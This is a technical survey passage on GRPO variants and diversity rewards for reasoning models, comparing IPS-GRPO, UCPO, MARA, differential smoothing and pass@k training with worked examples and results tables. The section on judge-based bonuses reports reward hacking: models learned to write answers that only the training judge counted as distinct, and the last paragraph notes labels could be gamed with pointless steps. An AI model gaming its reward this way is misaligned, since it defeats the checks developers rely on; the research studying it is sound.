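IPS-GRPO, the method of Sinha and colleagues, divides each reward by how common its outcome is in the group:

r / max(p̂, ε),

where p̂ is the share of rollouts with that outcome and ε is a small constant that limits the scaling. If the strategy counts as the outcome, A has a share of 5/8 and B a share of 1/8.

| | Each answer using A | The answer using B | Each wrong answer |
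|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain advantage | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Scaled reward | 1.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Scaled advantage | −0.17 | +2.54 | −0.85 |

The scaled rewards for A add up to 8, the same as B's single reward. GRPO then subtracts the group mean of 2, which leaves A's correct answers slightly below zero. A loses ground because it already makes up more than half of the group. Sinha and colleagues proved that, under gradient flow, each logit changes at the rate

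r_i − p_i Σ r_k,

which is zero when every outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With two correct strategies and right-or-wrong rewards, that means 50% each and no wrong answers.

The correction changes GRPO's advantages only in groups that contain B, so it does little for a strategy that is already very rare.

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO covered all four, and its distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 such regions, the improvement was smaller, with a distance of 0.00037 compared with 0.00052 for GRPO. The researchers also report less collapse, with no loss of performance, on molecule design and on reasoning tasks with several valid answers.

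A program can tell the outcomes apart in these tasks, but a mathematics problem usually has only one correct final answer. If the final answer counts as the outcome, all six correct answers in the example share one outcome, and each gets a scaled reward of 1.33. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then removes this common factor, and the advantages return to +0.58 and −1.73. Separating A from B therefore requires a way to label the strategy each answer uses.

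### Using improbable text as a sign of a rare strategy

Four methods use the probability that a model assigns to the whole answer instead of labels. They assume that an improbable correct answer is more likely to use a rare strategy.

The bonus proposed by He and colleagues uses only the order of these probabilities. They rank the G answers in a group from 0, the most likely, and set the reward to

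R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G).

A correct answer earns 0.75 if it is the most likely one and almost 1 if it is the least likely, while wrong answers still earn nothing. The researchers designed this reward after examining correct proofs sampled during GRPO training. Training had usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but had almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones.

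They drop groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong before applying the bonus. Otherwise, the bonus would give a group of eight correct answers slightly unequal rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn these small differences into full-sized advantages.

He and colleagues counted how many of 9,600 Lean theorems each version of the model proved during one pass of training, with 32 attempts per theorem. The fixed starting model proved 7,707, default GRPO 7,860 and GRPO with the bonus 8,023. The version with the bonus also had a KL penalty five times as strong, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference. Two other versions used the stronger penalty and went over each batch twice. The one with the bonus proved 8,065 theorems and the one without it 8,008. Going over a batch twice can itself make rare proofs more likely, because the first pass pushes likely proofs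 to the clipping limit and the second then acts mostly on the others.

UCPO, the method of Lochab and colleagues, adds a *uniformity penalty* to the objective:

log Z − τ KL(u ‖ q).

Here Z is the total probability of correct answers, q is the policy's distribution among them, and u gives each of them the same probability. In practice, UCPO shares out GRPO's total positive advantage unequally. With n correct answers in a group, answer i has the weight

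w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/π_i) / Σ (1/π_j),

where π_i is its probability, and its advantage is n × A⁺ × w_i.

Suppose each answer using A in the example is five times as probable as the one using B, and τ is 0.5. The A answers then have an advantage of +0.46 each, or 2.31 in total, and the B answer has +1.15. A's lead still grows, but half as fast as under plain GRPO. In the simple model, the weights multiply the drift by 1 − τ, so they slow it, or stop it if τ is 1, but do not reverse it. Lochab and colleagues proved that the objective's only optimum is uniform over correct answers, but this practical update does not follow the objective's gradient exactly. IPS-GRPO can reverse the drift because it scales the rewards before subtracting the group mean, whereas UCPO rescales the advantages after GRPO has subtracted the mean.

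MARA, the method of GX-Chen and colleagues, starts from the target distribution of KL-penalised training. Two answers are equally likely under that target when

R(y₁) − R(y₂) = β [ log π_base(y₂) − log π_base(y₁) ].

MARA takes a good answer z with a high base probability as an anchor and raises the rewards of the other good answers until this condition holds. A good answer y therefore gets

R(z) + β [ log π_base(z) − log π_base(y) ].

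If A's answer is nine times as likely as B's under the base model and β is 0.04, B's answer needs an extra reward of 0.088. At a β of 0.001 it needs only 0.0022. The extra reward disappears when β is zero, so MARA needs the KL penalty that many recipes now leave out.

*Differential smoothing*, from Gai and colleagues, treats correct and wrong answers differently. It changes the advantage of each answer as follows:

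- for a correct answer, A − γ₁ log π(y)
- for a wrong answer, A + γ₂ log π(y).

Since log-probabilities are negative, the least probable correct answers gain the most reward and the least probable wrong answers lose the most. On Countdown, Gai and colleagues set γ₁ to 0.03 for correct answers and γ₂ to 0.01 for wrong ones, so a correct answer with a log-probability of −40 gains 1.2 and a wrong one with the same log-probability loses 0.4. They argue that variety is useful only among correct answers, so rewarding it among wrong ones just lowers accuracy.

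MARA is closely related to the bonus that differential smoothing gives correct answers. In their theoretical analysis of differential smoothing, Gai and colleagues add −γ log π_base(y) to the reward of each correct answer y, where π_base(y) is the base model's probability of that answer. MARA's reward has the same form with γ equal to β, plus a constant. In the target distribution, this bonus raises the base model's ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers to the power 1 − γ/β. A 9-to-1 ratio becomes 3 to 1 when γ is half of β, 1 to 1 when they are equal, and 1 to 9 when γ is twice β.

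All four methods can reward unusual wording as if it were an unusual strategy. Two answers with the same strategy might have log-probabilities of −100 and −110 because one is longer, whereas a 9-to-1 preference between strategies adds a difference of only 2.2. UCPO's weight formula would then count the longer answer as 22,000 times rarer and give it almost all of the share reserved for rare answers. Ranking limits this error, but it can still put a wordy version of A ahead of B.

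### What these methods gain in pass@k

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 followed by average pass@64, in per cent. It includes results for training on pass@k, which rewards batches of attempts.

| Starting model | GRPO | Pass@k training | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 35.1 / 77.9 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
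| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO scored 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than GRPO at 64 attempts, and pass@1 fell noticeably only for the smallest model. UCPO beat the best of the other methods tested by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 13 points on AIME24 for Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four problems out of 30.

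These averages compare trained models with each other, so they don't show whether UCPO keeps the coverage of the model it started from. Gai and colleagues compared differential smoothing with the base model, using up to 8,192 attempts per problem. The table gives the difference from the base model in percentage points.

| Attempts | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
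| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 4,096 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO fell behind the base model between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts, while differential smoothing was still ahead of the base model at 8,192. That final lead of 1.6 points is small and has no confidence interval, so it is safer to conclude that differential smoothing avoided GRPO's loss than that it extended coverage. Differential smoothing was slightly behind GRPO at 16, 64 and 128 attempts. On five mathematics benchmarks, its gains over GRPO ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and from 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64.

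Gai and colleagues also examined when extra variety helps. On four kinds of task, they added an ordinary entropy bonus, which applies to wrong answers too, and compared its effect with the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem.

| Task | Distinct correct solutions | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
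| Countdown, smaller version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. But the pattern makes sense, because when a problem has only one workable solution, trying different strategies mostly produces more wrong answers.

### Rewarding a batch for a single success

Pass@k training ignores how the answers differ and rewards a batch of k attempts if at least one is correct. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived an unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient from n rollouts, of which c are correct. Each correct answer has a weight of k/n, and each wrong one has a weight of

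(k/n) × [ 1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1) ].

The expression in square brackets is the chance that k − 1 rollouts drawn from the others include a correct one. A wrong answer therefore gets credit for batches that succeed without it. On average, adding the same amount to every weight has no effect, so only the gap between the two weights matters.

With k = 4 and one correct answer among eight, the correct answer has a weight of 0.50 and each wrong answer has 0.21. In the example with strategies A and B, six of the eight answers are correct, so every batch of four contains a correct answer. All eight answers then have a weight of 0.50, and the group gives no useful signal. The reward doesn't favor B, but A's lead stops growing on this problem.

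Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, started from GRPO and arrived at a similar method. They give each batch of k rollouts the highest reward of any rollout in it, then compute advantages across batches. They first split the rollouts into separate batches, then drew overlapping batches at random, and finally used a formula that covers all possible batches. Random overlapping batches reached about the same pass@k as separate batches while using a quarter of the rollouts. Like Bayesian Boundary Gating, both versions of pass@k training shift training away from problems the model already solves often.

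Chen and colleagues expect a model trained this way to produce varied answers. On a single problem with fixed success rates, however, pass@k is highest when every attempt uses the best strategy. Varied answers raise pass@k when the model cannot tell which strategy a problem needs. In the earlier example of two problems that look alike, one needs strategy A, which succeeds 80% of the time, and the other needs C, which succeeds 20% of the time. Training on pass@1 favours always using A, which gives an average pass@1 of 0.40 and pass@8 of 0.50. The best mix for pass@8 uses A 36% of the time and C 64%, which raises pass@8 to 0.80 but lowers pass@1 to 0.21.

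Walder and Karkhanis found a milder trade-off of this kind on MATH. The error margins on these scores are between 0.5 and 0.9 points.

| Model | k used in training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

They report that changing k gradually during training can improve both scores. Chen and colleagues found no loss of pass@1, but Lochab and colleagues found that pass@k training lowered it by 4.7 to 6.7 points compared with GRPO. The starting points may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues started with a model that had already gone through ordinary RLVR and made its early gains in pass@1. A model that begins with pass@k training gets little reward for becoming more reliable on problems it already solves in some attempts.

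### When training supplies the label

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the reward measures variety directly. Two existing methods measure surface variety. DQO represents each answer in a group as an embedding and adds a bonus based on the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the embeddings. For two embeddings with a cosine similarity of c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is close to zero when the answers are nearly the same. DIVER adds a bonus only to correct answers. One version rewards text that overlaps little with the other answers, and the second rewards equations that no other answer contains.

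The table gives approach coverage, the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct answers. For the 3B model, it shows the average and standard deviation across three training runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, text | 1.61 ± 0.09 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.75 ± 0.12 | 1.57 |

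None of the three methods clearly beat GRPO on the 3B model, and all of them did worse on the 7B model. After 200 training steps on the 3B model, DQO kept more approaches than GRPO (1.59 against 1.45), but its pass@1 was lower (26% against 31%).

DIVER maintained the diversity measures it rewarded, largely because the model wrote the same methods in more ways. Lee and colleagues compared answers from steps 25 and 100 of a run that rewarded varied text. Text variety rose between those steps, and about 81% of the rise came from larger differences between answers that used the same approach. In the run that rewarded distinct equations, equations also became more varied among answers with the same approach, while their variety across approaches hardly changed.

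The researchers then replaced the surface measure with a judge model that sorts correct answers by approach. They used a 35-billion-parameter open Qwen model because calling GPT-5.2 throughout training would have cost too much. If the judge puts n correct answers to a problem in the same cluster, each earns a bonus of 1/n, 1/√n or √(3/(n + 2)), depending on the version. In the example group, the 1/√n version gives each A answer a bonus of 0.45 and the B answer a bonus of 1.

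The next table compares the 3B model's approach coverage as measured by the training judge and by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

| Training | GPT-5.2 | Qwen judge used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Bonus of √(3/(n + 2)) | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

All three bonuses left fewer approaches than plain GRPO when GPT-5.2 was the judge. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge for the base model and the GRPO model, but fewer for every model trained with a judge's bonus. With the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write answers that only the training judge classified as distinct.

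The 1/n bonus makes it likely that the model will learn to disguise strategy A as other strategies. The total bonus on a problem equals the number of clusters, so the model can raise it either by using another strategy or by writing A in a form that the judge mistakes for one. A disguised A answer gets the same bonus as a real B answer and is correct as often as any other A answer. If B is harder for the model to carry out, the disguised A answer has a higher expected reward. Each time an unusual layout or notation leads the judge to create a separate cluster, the next update makes it more likely.

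The exploitation was limited, though. Even by the Qwen judge's count, coverage after training with the bonuses ranged only from 0.05 below GRPO's to 0.08 above it. Training with the bonuses preserved the score from that judge more than the model's real range of approaches, but it did not raise the score much. The experiment used one small model, and a stronger judge might be harder to exploit.

Frequency scaling by strategy would have the same weakness. If a judge wrongly puts one of the example's five A answers in its own cluster, that answer gets a scaled reward of 8, the same as the B answer, while the other four A answers get 2.

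### Which methods kept strategies and which only raised pass@k

Lochab and colleagues also report that UCPO increased variety among correct answers. They measured the share of expressions in a correct answer that appear in no other correct answer to the same problem, which is essentially what DIVER's equation bonus rewards. On AIME problems, this share rose from 0.150 with GRPO to 0.218 with UCPO, the 45% gain that the paper highlights. The average gain over four sets of benchmarks was 18%.

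UCPO does not reward distinct equations, so training did not directly push the model to inflate this measure. But the DIVER experiment shows that equations can become more varied without any new approach, and UCPO favours improbable text, including unusual notation. The measure may also rise when a model solves more problems only occasionally, because equations have fewer chances to repeat among two or three correct answers. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses more strategies.

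The methods differ in how directly anyone has tested their effect on strategies.

| Method | What earns extra reward | Evidence of variety besides pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| IPS-GRPO | Outcomes that are infrequent in the group | Spread over outcomes that a program can identify |
| MARA | Good answers the base model finds improbable | Variety of outputs from language and chemical models |
| UCPO | Correct answers the current model finds improbable | Distinct equations |
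| Differential smoothing | Correct answers the current model finds improbable | None |
| Bonus for unlikely answers | Correct answers that rank low in probability | Entropy of Lean tactics and premises |
| Pass@k training | Batches with at least one success | Entropy of Lean tactics and premises |
| DQO, DIVER and judge bonuses | Varied embeddings, text, equations or clusters | Approach coverage, which fell |

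In the Lean experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues, both methods kept tactics more varied than plain GRPO did. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved quality and diversity without any external measure of diversity in the reward, but outputs can differ while using the same strategy.

Frequency scaling by strategy is easiest to try where a program can label each solution's strategy. For database queries, the label could be the structure of the query, as in the work of Moussa and colleagues, and for Lean proofs it could be the opening tactic. A model could still game these labels by adding a pointless join or a tactic that changes nothing, so the program would have to remove redundant steps before counting strategies.
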